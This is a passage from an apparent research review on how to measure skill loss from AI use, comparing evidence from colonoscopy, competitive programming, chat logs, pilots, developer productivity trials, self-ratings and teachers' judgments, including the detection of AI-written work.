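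In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had reallocated their skill. When AI reliably monitors for polyps, doctors may focus less on finding them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This shift could be sensible, but the Polish records contain no measure showing improvement elsewhere. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

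### Later studies of the same skill

Two other studies have not found a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

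| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The adjusted fall of 31% in Poland lies outside that range. But a 24% fall in the odds would still lower the experienced doctors' detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss that a hospital would care about.

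The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who largely ignore a tool would lose little when it is removed. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in their last phase.

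Pedersen and colleagues point to another difference that could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect is mainly on attention, it may fade once people know the AI is gone. Splitting the last phase into weeks would help test this, because an average over about a hundred colonoscopies could hide a bad start followed by a quick recovery.

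The third study resembles the Polish one more closely, since doctors again switched between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years, during which half of the examination rooms had AI. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had already been finding many adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI were on the study team. (It also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors; all 19 were highly experienced.) Doctors can improve for many other reasons over three years, and that improvement may have outweighed some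 harm from the AI.

None of the three studies compares the doctors with similar ones who never had AI. A much larger American study, reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), shows how researchers could do this. It compared colonoscopies at 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals that received AI with those at 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors achieved the 54.9% with AI available. If the hospitals had also switched the AI off on some days, comparing those days with the hospitals that never had it would have shown whether the doctors' unaided skill was falling behind.

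### Competitive programmers and their practice habits

Hospitals at least know which days the AI was on. Researchers without that information may try to infer AI use from how people work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, did this with 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising and competing at programming. Anyone can use AI to practise there, and its contests are unsupervised. Some users also compete in person, without AI, at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students.

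Yao looked for signs of AI use in practice records. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into a score, which he calls an AI-prompt signature, and compared it with how people's contest ratings changed after ChatGPT's release.

Among 5,283 users who did not appear on the lists of finalists, a signature one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain 18 points smaller, about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relation among the 1,407 users who were on those lists. Among ICPC finalists who had begun competing after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature tended to be on teams that scored higher. The difference was small, about 0.12 more problems solved for a shift of one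 standard deviation, and the sample was only 67 people.

Yao's explanation is that two ways of using AI can leave the same traces. Some people let it replace their practice, while others practise just as hard and use it to learn more. The contests' qualifying rounds prohibit AI, which keeps out most people who let it replace practice, so a stronger signature among the finalists mainly reflects using AI to learn. This agrees with the experiments in which people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than those who asked for answers.

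But the signature may not measure AI use at all. Established users did not change their habits when ChatGPT came out. People who joined the site before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, had practice records much like those of later joiners at the same stage of their careers. The newest group of users solved no more of the easiest problems at the first attempt than the earliest group did, although AI would get those problems right most reliably. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain these facts just as well as AI does.

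The ratings are also a poor measure of unassisted skill, because people can use AI in the contests that determine them. Codeforces has banned this since September 2024 but cannot enforce the ban. The ICPC scores avoid this problem, but each belongs to a team of three. The finalists may also have had coaches and carefully chosen exercises, which could weaken the link between practice habits and results even if they used AI no differently from the other group. When Yao included less active users in the rating comparison, finalists with a stronger signature also gained less, so the contrast between the two groups is fragile.

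Yao also describes two studies that had better information about AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it. Each outage was an unplanned removal test, and the result suggests that workers had learned something from the AI, although handling chats quickly is only part of the job. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some of them AI and later set everyone a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor, so the average alone would have hidden both those who gained and those who fell behind.

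### Chat logs without tests, and with them

The company that runs a chatbot can study students' AI use directly from their conversations. For its *Anthropic Education Report* (2025), Anthropic analysed university students' conversations with Claude and classed about 47% as direct requests, in which the student sought an answer or a finished piece of work with little engagement. Such conversations are much better evidence of what students ask for than their essays, from which an instructor has to infer AI use.

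The 47% is a reason for concern, given how people who mainly asked for answers fared in the experiments, but nobody tested these students. A student who has already solved a problem can ask for the answer just to check the result, while another can argue with the chatbot at length until it produces the whole essay. The log would show more engagement from the second student, even if the first had learned more.

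The share of conversations that are direct can also differ from the share of students who have them. If five of 50 students had eight direct conversations each and the other 45 had one collaborative conversation each, 47% of the conversations (40 of 85) would be direct, but only 10% of the students would have had a direct conversation. To estimate how many people are at risk, a company would have to group conversations by user, and it would still miss what those users did with other chatbots or without one.

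A trial in Estonia by the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI is meant to provide the missing data by linking students' chat logs to their test results. OpenAI has also developed a suite of tools for measuring learning outcomes over time. With logs and tests for the same people, researchers could check whether students who make many direct requests learn less, and whether this holds among students with the same starting scores. They could also learn which features of a conversation predict a poor result, so that a company could look for those features in the chats of users it cannot test.

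Researchers would still need random assignment to show that the way students used AI caused their results. They would also have to include students who hardly used the chatbot, because if they analysed only the active users, they could mistake the habits of keen students for an effect of AI. And they would need to ask about other chatbots, because a student with an empty log may have done the homework with a different one.

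## Users' own reports compared with logs and tests

A company could ask its users whether they are losing skills. Users know things that logs don't record, such as whether they understood an answer before pasting it, or whether they did half the work with a different chatbot. But some of the instructors Gu and colleagues interviewed described an illusion of competence among their students. If that illusion is common, the users who have lost the most skill may be the least likely to report it.

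Overreliance is hard to report because users can describe only the AI errors they noticed. Someone who unknowingly accepted three false claims from an AI last month would honestly report accepting none. To check how accurate such reports are, researchers need to compare them with logs or test results from the same people.

### Buying help with logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues collected all of these in an experiment that took about an hour. In each puzzle, participants put six objects in the one order that satisfied five rules. They had two attempts and then saw the solution, so they could learn as they went. They first worked without AI for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and finally without AI again.

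In the middle phase, 42 people worked alone and 82 could press a button for help. Each press revealed the correct place of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake, so bad advice can't explain any later difference. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The researchers assigned the deduction at random so they could change how much people used the AI without telling anyone to use it.

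| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | none | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correctly placed objects per minute, first to last phase | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

All three groups improved, and the group offered cheap AI help improved least. If the help had no effect, a gap this large between that group and the group without AI would still appear about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence of missed skill formation. The difference in speed is clearer. In the last phase, people who had been offered cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had worked without AI, though they were just as accurate.

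Only 49 of the 82 people with access asked for help. They later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for everyone else, but weaker participants may have been more likely to ask.

Wu and colleagues then used each person's score in the middle phase to predict their score in the last one. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6% of what they achieved. For the others, it was too low by 0.15. A single line fitted to both groups will overpredict for one if it underpredicts for the other, so the important result is the difference of 0.37 between the two errors. People who had asked for help did worse in the last phase than people with the same middle-phase score who had not.

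The mistaken forecast came from the researchers' calculation, not from the participants. It shows the error that any user or supervisor would make by taking assisted work at face value. The closing questionnaire asked participants how confident they had felt, but Wu and colleagues did not compare those answers with the scores.

### Ability, change and time spent alone

Wu and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to separate what people learned from what they could already do and from luck on the few puzzles in each test. The model estimates quantities that can't be observed directly and gives a range of plausible values for each. It treats accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of an underlying ability. A person's ability in the last phase, θ₃, is their initial ability, θ₁, plus a change, δ.

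The model also estimates how δ depends on where people started and on their "solo share" *S*, the fraction of time they spent on a puzzle before first asking for help. With θ₁ and *S* both measured from the average, in standard deviations, the result is approximately:

expected δ = 0.67 − 0.53 θ₁ + 0.13 *S*

A person of average starting ability who worked alone for an average share of the time gained 0.67. Someone who started one standard deviation higher gained only 0.14, probably because they had less left to learn. Among people with the same starting ability, those who spent more time working alone gained more.

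The evidence for that last effect is weak. Its plausible range runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and the range includes zero once the model also accounts for the price of help. The 75 of 124 participants who never asked for help count as having worked alone all the time, so the estimate is partly a comparison of users with non-users. Participants also chose when to ask.

When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no relation to learning. If this holds more widely, asking users how often they use AI would help little, even if everyone answered accurately. A log that only counts requests would have the same weakness. It would need to record how long people worked before each request, but a chatbot can't record this if they do their thinking before they open it.

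Some people also gave inaccurate answers about whether they had used the AI. Wu and colleagues excluded eight people whose answers disagreed with the log. That is between 7% and 9% of the participants who had access to AI, the only ones whose answers were compared with the log. They only had to remember whether they had pressed one button within the past hour, and some of the errors may have been carelessness. Recalling six months of work with several chatbots would be much harder. Excluding the eight was reasonable for a study of learning, but a study of self-reports would need to keep them.

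### Confidence and test answers in a graduate course

In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed two graduate courses in research methods for a semester. Students worked with a chatbot instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers, and were supposed to state their own position first. Among the 18 students who completed an AI literacy questionnaire twice, the average self-rating rose from 204 to 229 points.

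One of the courses, on data science, also included three questions with right answers. The table shows the results beside some of the ratings, from 1 to 3, that the same 11 students gave themselves.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating: working with external data | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| Self-rating: working with geographic data | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| Self-rating: evaluating AI-generated code | 1.64 | 2.36 |
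| Correct: what pivoting data means | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Correct: what faceting a chart is for | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Correct: what tokenisation means | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Zahra and colleagues conclude that students rated their abilities higher afterwards but did not perform better. None of the three test questions showed a statistically significant change, but correct answers across all three rose from 27 of 33 to 31 of 33. The students started with such high scores that they could hardly have improved more. The questions also tested different things from the self-ratings, so a student could correctly report having learned to make maps from geographic data without getting better at defining tokenisation.

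Not all the self-ratings rose, either. Zahra and colleagues group critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking with the performance results, but they measured both with questionnaires, and neither changed significantly. With so few students and no comparison group, the study can't show that confidence rose more than skill. It does show how easily someone could report that a course succeeded by looking only at the self-ratings.

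The chat records also had problems, because students submitted them themselves. Of 104 submissions, nine had no retrievable content and another 20 did not mark who had written what, including several that contained only the chatbot's side. Records that users select and paste are partly self-reports, which is why Zahra and colleagues recommend having the system save chats automatically.

### Ranking oneself and noticing a change

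Self-ratings can agree well with tests. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, how much they knew about machine learning, then gave them a 15-question test. Self-ratings of general machine learning knowledge correlated with test performance at 0.71, and self-ratings of knowledge about language models at 0.60.

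The participants ranged from undergraduates with no background in the subject to doctoral students. This makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because someone who has taken three courses on machine learning knows that they know more than someone who has taken none. Still, a correlation of 0.71 is far higher than one would expect if people had no idea how much they knew.

But the students rated themselves only once, before the experiment gave some of them AI to study with. A correlation at one point in time shows whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, but not whether their ratings change when their skill does. Suppose four analysts score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test and give themselves exactly those marks. Two years later, each scores 15 points lower but gives the same self-rating. The correlation is 1 both times, although all four have missed their decline.

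People can rank themselves using their degrees, their grades and how often colleagues ask them for help, but none of these changes when a skill fades. To notice a decline, they would have to remember how well they used to do and compare it with a recent attempt without AI. Someone who uses AI every day may not have made such an attempt for months, and good assisted work may hide the loss.

A company should therefore be careful with a questionnaire validated by giving it once alongside a test. To check whether it detects de-skilling, researchers would have to give both twice and see whether people whose test scores fell also lowered their self-ratings.

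### Pilots who fly by hand

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do much of their flying. In *Diminishing Skills?* (AeroSafety World, 2010), airline captain Michael Gillen describes a study of 30 pilots at US airlines. He asked whether they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument landing approach and a missed approach using only basic instruments. All agreed that they could, 53% strongly and 47% somewhat.

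The pilots then flew these manoeuvres and a holding pattern in a simulator, without a briefing. An examiner graded each from 1 to 5, where 4 is the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The average grades ranged from 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2 for the take-off. Gillen concludes that the pilots had a false sense of confidence.

That is somewhat too harsh. A grade of 3 means the pilot made small deviations and promptly corrected them, so a pilot who earned it could reasonably say "I can fly this". The question also left out the holding pattern, where pilots got their worst grades. The pilots were overconfident if they meant they could still meet the certificate standard, but the question didn't specify a standard.

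Of the same pilots, 79% agreed that their basic instrument skills had got worse over time, whereas the four analysts did not notice the change at all. Pilots may notice more because airlines regularly make them fly by hand in simulators, while few people who write with a chatbot ever have to sit an exam without it. However, Gillen had no earlier grades for these pilots, so nobody can tell whether those who reported the steepest decline had lost the most skill.

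In *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) retested newly qualified private pilots with the same in-flight test they had taken for their licences, so later results could be compared with earlier ones. Of the 42 pilots who started, 21 were available for the last check. Performance fell significantly on nearly every task, and for pilots who had received no further training, most of the decline occurred in the first eight months. The pilots lost skill because they had flown too little, not because of automation.

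The researchers also asked the pilots to predict their performance before each check and judge it afterwards. At eight months, the pilots were moderately accurate about their overall proficiency but inaccurate about particular tasks. This is a serious limitation because someone who knows only that they are rusty doesn't know what to practise. Written exam scores fell too, but they were unrelated to errors in the air at that check. A company that replaced a practical test with a quiz could likewise get scores unrelated to practical performance.

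Reported practice isn't a reliable substitute for a test either. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' manual flying. Werfelman (2015) reports that the 16 airline pilots they tested in a Boeing 747 simulator were still good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft, even those who said they rarely practised, but that some of their thinking skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A questionnaire about hours of hand-flying would have raised concern about the pilots' control of the aircraft instead of these thinking skills.

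### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even though speed should be easier to judge than skill because people can time their work. The trial was run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

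The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers knew roughly how long they had worked, but they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI. Users who say whether AI has weakened their skills must similarly imagine how good they would be by now if they had never used it. They also have less evidence to base this on than the developers, who had just done other tasks without AI.

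The 19% is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits 4% faster, though both margins of error include no change. METR thinks the true speed-up is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial is now unreliable.

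A typical developer who kept saying "AI makes me faster" would have been wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later.

Refusals like these could also bias tests of how well people work without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels this way may be able to work well without AI but prefer not to. But if the people who depend most on AI decline the test, the remaining scores will overstate how capable the group is without it.

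Developers do seem to have had some sense of where AI would help, even though people in the earlier trial had badly misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Self-ratings of knowledge may likewise be better at showing where people know more or less than at showing how much they know.

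Asking the question in several ways doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers were mostly consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between similar questions is closer to reliability than to validity.

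Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because knowing about the earlier trial made them more accurate or too cautious. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers, though the survey did not test whether managers judge any better.

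### Surveys without a test

Much of the alarming evidence about AI and critical thinking comes from surveys that relied on users' self-reports and included no tests. For example, *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated how much they trusted and used generative AI, and how strongly they agreed with statements about their habits of thought in coursework.

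Students who used AI more reported weaker thinking habits. For each standard deviation of additional use, reported reflection was 0.66 standard deviations lower, critical thinking 0.41 lower and the need to understand things 0.21 lower. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which routine use weakens these habits, which leads to more reliance. But they acknowledge that a survey taken at one time shows only associations. Students who never much enjoyed puzzling things out may use AI more for that reason.

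The questions also may not have measured separate things. Answers about reflection were more strongly related, whether positively or negatively, to trust in AI (0.84) than to critical thinking (0.66). Reflection and critical thinking are both habits of careful thought, so one would expect a closer relation between them. Both figures are below the usual cutoff of 0.90, so the questionnaire passed its formal check. Still, some students may have answered every question based on their general attitude to AI, much like the halo effect in old ratings of teachers.

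The survey shows how students see themselves and suggests whom to test first. Students who were confident with computers, comfortable with risk and keen on technology were more prone to the pattern, and more experience with AI didn't protect them. A company that assumed its most technically confident users were safe might leave out the people it should test.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe what they had used it for (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 examples the researchers kept. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves.

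That pattern is compatible with overreliance, but also with good sense, because people should check less when an AI is dependable at a task. Telling the two apart would require examining the AI's output in those 936 cases and counting the errors participants missed. Participants couldn't give that number themselves, although 114 of them mentioned comparing the AI's answers with outside sources or their own expertise.

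Lee and colleagues also asked whether six kinds of thinking, such as recalling facts or breaking down a problem, took more or less effort with AI than without it. People mostly reported less effort. Effort and ability are different quantities, so these reports don't prove that AI weakens the mind. A translator who lets AI write the first draft will report less effort, whether or not she can still translate as well as before. Falling effort can even be a sign of growing skill, since experts find a task easier than beginners do.

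Lee and colleagues' survey can't show whether anyone has lost a skill. The researchers did ask how confident people were that they could do each task without AI, which comes closer to measuring unassisted performance. If the participants had then done some of those tasks alone, the researchers could have checked whether that confidence was justified.

Lee and colleagues asked people about their actions because people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. But they point out that somebody may read an AI's draft closely, judge it good and send it unchanged. The document would then look the same as one its sender had never read. An instructor or supervisor who sees only the document can't tell which happened, but the sender usually can.

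## How accurate instructors' judgments are, and where they fail

METR's advice to ask managers instead of workers is untested, but researchers have tested teachers' judgments for decades. They ask teachers to rate their students' achievement in a subject, then calculate the correlation between the ratings and the students' scores on a test.

### Ranking students in a class

Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012), in *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' academic achievement*, combined 75 studies of this kind and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, added older and newer studies, bringing the total to 122 studies and 85,878 students. The average correlation was 0.58, or 0.65 after correcting for imprecise ratings and tests. Accuracy varied a lot between studies, and Kaufmann estimates that 80% of settings have a correlation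 between 0.42 and 0.74.

If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a teacher whose ratings correlate with scores at the average of 0.58 would pick the higher scorer of two random students about 70% of the time. The figure is 64% at a correlation of 0.42 and 77% at 0.74. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so teachers know a good deal about their students but still put many pairs in the wrong order.

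Instructors who report on AI may do worse than this. Kaufmann's newest studies date from 2018, when students had presumably done most of the work their teachers saw themselves. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller also found that teachers were more accurate when they knew which test the researchers would use and when they made very specific judgments. A professor who says that AI is weakening students' critical thinking is making a general judgment with no particular test in mind.

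Critical thinking may also be harder to judge than knowledge of a subject. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) combined 33 studies of how well teachers judge qualities such as intelligence and creativity, and found an average correlation of 0.43.

Students with uneven abilities are also hard to judge accurately. Südkamp, Praetorius and Spinath (2018), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy concerning consistent and inconsistent student profiles*, compared 43 teachers' judgments with the test scores and self-reports of 743 students. The teachers overestimated how consistent their students' ability, motivation, confidence and anxiety were with one another. AI could make uneven students more common, for example by letting someone who designs programs well get by without learning to debug them. An instructor who considers that student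 good overall may not notice the gap.

### Judging a decline between classes

Ranking the students in one class is easier than judging whether students have got worse over time. An instructor ranking a class can directly compare thirty essays that answer the same question and were marked in the same week. To judge a decline, the instructor must compare those essays with ones from three years ago, which answered a different question and have probably been thrown away.

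As with users' self-ratings, a high correlation is weak evidence that instructors can do this second task. *A more comprehensive, more reliable multilevel approach* (Lohmann, Machts and colleagues, 2025) divides accuracy into three parts: rank, whether the teacher puts students in the right order; level, whether the average estimate matches the average score; and differentiation, whether the estimates are spread as widely as the scores. If AI weakens a whole class, the average score falls. A teacher who ranks students perfectly could still miss that drop, or report one that never happened.

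*A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments* (Urhahne and Wijnia, 2021) covers 40 years of research and finds that teachers usually overestimate how well students will do on standardised tests. A constant error would not affect comparisons between classes, because an instructor who always guesses 10 points too high will still guess 5 points lower when the average score falls by 5. But suppose the average score falls from 60 to 55 while polished AI-assisted homework raises the instructor's overestimate from 10 points to 20. The instructor's estimate would then rise from 70 to 75 even though scores had fallen.

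Instructors' impressions of whole classes can also differ widely. At an online workshop on assessment in July 2026, attended by about 70 computing educators, two instructors estimated how many of their students were interested in the subject but needed grades and structure to keep going. One said 20% and the other said 60%. Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026) stress in the workshop report, *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, that nobody measured anything. The two instructors taught different students, so both could be right.

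None of the studies described here asked instructors which students had lost a skill, or failed to build one, because of AI and then tested those students. The older correlations therefore give only a rough idea of how accurate such reports are. Each likely error has to be worked out separately, and the errors don't all bias the reports in the same direction.

### Homework and office hours

AI-assisted homework makes weak students look stronger, so instructors who judge by it will underestimate any loss of skill. Fan notes that a student who handed an assignment to AI and one who learned from discussing it with AI can submit identical work. Instructors may also be reading less of the work themselves, which gives them fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Fan cites an Anthropic report in which educators handed over the grading in nearly half of their AI conversations about assessment.

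Conversation is a better check, but students can prepare for it too. Some workshop participants had seen students do well in oral exams by carefully studying AI-written work they could not have produced themselves. Another participant had asked students for transcripts of their evaluations of AI output, and found that the students had used AI to write them.

Once instructors stop trusting homework, they can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the class. If they assume that AI wrote every good assignment, they will give no credit to students who wrote their own.

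When fewer students come to office hours, the mix of students an instructor meets can change. Gu and colleagues cite several studies in which students sought much less help from instructors and other people, which those studies largely attribute to AI. Suppose 20 students used to come each week, five of them badly lost and the rest with small questions. If 12 of those with small questions now ask a chatbot instead, eight students still come, including the five who are lost. Lost students now make up 63% of visitors, up from 25%, although no student has become weaker.

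One workshop participant said that the strongest students never come to office hours. If so, an instructor who judges from office hours would overestimate de-skilling. But if the students who stay away are the ones who let AI do their homework, as one of Gu and colleagues' interviewees suspected, the instructor would underestimate it. An instructor can't tell which kind of student is missing without testing the whole class.

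### Recognising AI-written work

Before blaming AI for a student's weakness, an instructor usually has to work out whether the student used it. The table shows how well different people recognised AI-written text. The results come from Waltzer and colleagues (2023), a systematic review called *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), and *Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on writing education that describes a test of people who often write with language models.

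| Who judged | What they judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 high school teachers | Pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT | 70% correct | Waltzer and colleagues |
| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% correct | *Is it Cake or is it AI?* |
| 20 instructors | Academic writing | 28% chance of recognising machine-written text | *Is it Cake or is it AI?* |
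| 2 expert raters | Application statements for a physical therapy programme | 97% and 99% of AI-written statements recognised | *Is it Cake or is it AI?* |
| 5 frequent users of language models | 300 non-fiction articles | 1 mistake, by majority vote | *Beyond Detection* |

Some people are clearly very good at spotting AI text, and practice with language models seems to help. The five frequent users did well even when AI text had been paraphrased to disguise it. But they voted as a group, which cancels out individual mistakes, while an instructor usually marks alone. The 28% is less bad than it looks, because instructors who hesitate to call anything machine-written will miss most AI texts but will rarely accuse an innocent student.

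Waltzer and colleagues also found that teachers' confidence did not predict their accuracy. In experiments by Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), reported in *Do teachers spot AI?*, 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers could not pick out ChatGPT's texts among students' essays. There were some signs that the experienced teachers judged more accurately, but both groups were overconfident.

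The people in these tests knew that some texts came from AI, so instructors marking as usual may notice even less. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented students and submitted AI-written work in their names without telling the markers. According to EdTech Chronicle, 94% of it went undetected.

AI-written code is probably even harder for instructors to recognize than AI-written prose. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) argues that code has fewer stylistic features than prose, and that instructors have no original to compare it with, unlike in ordinary plagiarism.

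Instructors miss so much AI-written work that they underestimate how many students use AI. They may also overestimate how much AI harms its users, because the students they catch are likely to be the careless ones. One workshop participant asked a student which key had produced the emoji in their code and got no answer. A student who had read the AI's code closely would have removed the emoji and perhaps learned something from the code, but the instructor would never have counted that student as an AI user.

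Detection software adds errors of its own. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they regularly used such software. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, so every flag was a false alarm. The detectors' false alarm rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. Detectors that rely on word predictability often flagged the work of non-native English writers.

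Even a detector much better than the worst of these would mislead an instructor. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 used AI, and the software catches 80% of them but flags 10% of the others. It would flag 16 AI users and 8 students who wrote their own essays, so a third of the flagged students would be innocent. If some of those eight struggle in the exam because English is their second language, the instructor may well blame AI. Workshop participants who had tried detectors reported many false positives, and their group ruled out using detectors.

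### Attributing a poor exam to AI

Knowing exactly who used AI would not show what caused a gap between assignment and exam scores. Fan's reanalysis covers 181 university students from StudyChat, a public dataset of students' conversations with an AI assistant and their grades. Fan compared each student's assignment scores with the same student's exam scores, so the large gap between them can't come from comparing different people. But students usually have days to finish an assignment and can look things up, while an exam may cover half a semester in an hour, so there would be a gap even without AI.

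Suppose students in a course averaged 84 on assignments and 68 on the exam before chatbots, and now average 92 and 65. An instructor who blames AI for the whole 27-point gap is ignoring the 16 points that were already there. The gap grew by 11 points, eight from higher assignment scores and three from lower exam scores. Only the three-point drop on the exam could reflect weaker unassisted skill, and it could also have another cause.

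The StudyChat conversations should help, because researchers can compare students who used the assistant in different ways. Fan tried this, but 181 students were too few to detect any plausible difference. Two groups of 90 would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly what some experiments have found, but Fan expects smaller differences in everyday coursework. An instructor with one class of 40 who thinks that the heavy AI users did worse in the exam has much less evidence than Fan had.

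One workshop participant, whose students take four 50-minute exams at a testing centre, saw scores drop by five points from one semester to the next, and students complained that they had run out of time. The participant suspected that students were now doing their assignments with AI. That may be right, since people who have practised less tend to work more slowly. But a slightly longer set of questions would have produced the same complaints and the same drop. The instructor could test these explanations by giving a new class the old exam.

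Instructors probably overestimate the decline when they change how they test students, such as by moving to paper exams, though this is a conjecture, since none of the studies here measured the effect. An instructor who replaces a take-home exam with a supervised one will probably see an especially large fall, because the old scores included whatever help students got at home. The error should be greatest in the first year, because later classes take the same kind of exam and their scores are easier to compare. But as students get used to writing code on paper, their growing familiarity with the format could hide a continuing decline. One workshop participant has students type their answers on laptops under supervision, which at least keeps the way they write the same.

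Instructors may also blame AI for the effects of the pandemic, though this is a conjecture. The mistake would be easy to make because someone who was 13 when schools closed in 2020 would typically have started university in 2024 or 2025, when chatbots were already common. An instructor might correctly notice that this student lacks basic algebra but be wrong about why. This error would affect instructors' reports of what AI has done to students, but not their reports of what students can do.

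### Remembering earlier students

An instructor without old exam results has to compare today's students with remembered ones, and memory seems to be biased in favour of the past. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) reports three studies in which a total of 3,458 American adults compared today's children with those of their own childhood. On average, people thought that children now respect their elders less and enjoy reading less. The most widely read were the most likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading, and those with the highest vocabulary test scores were the most likely to think that children are becoming less intelligent.

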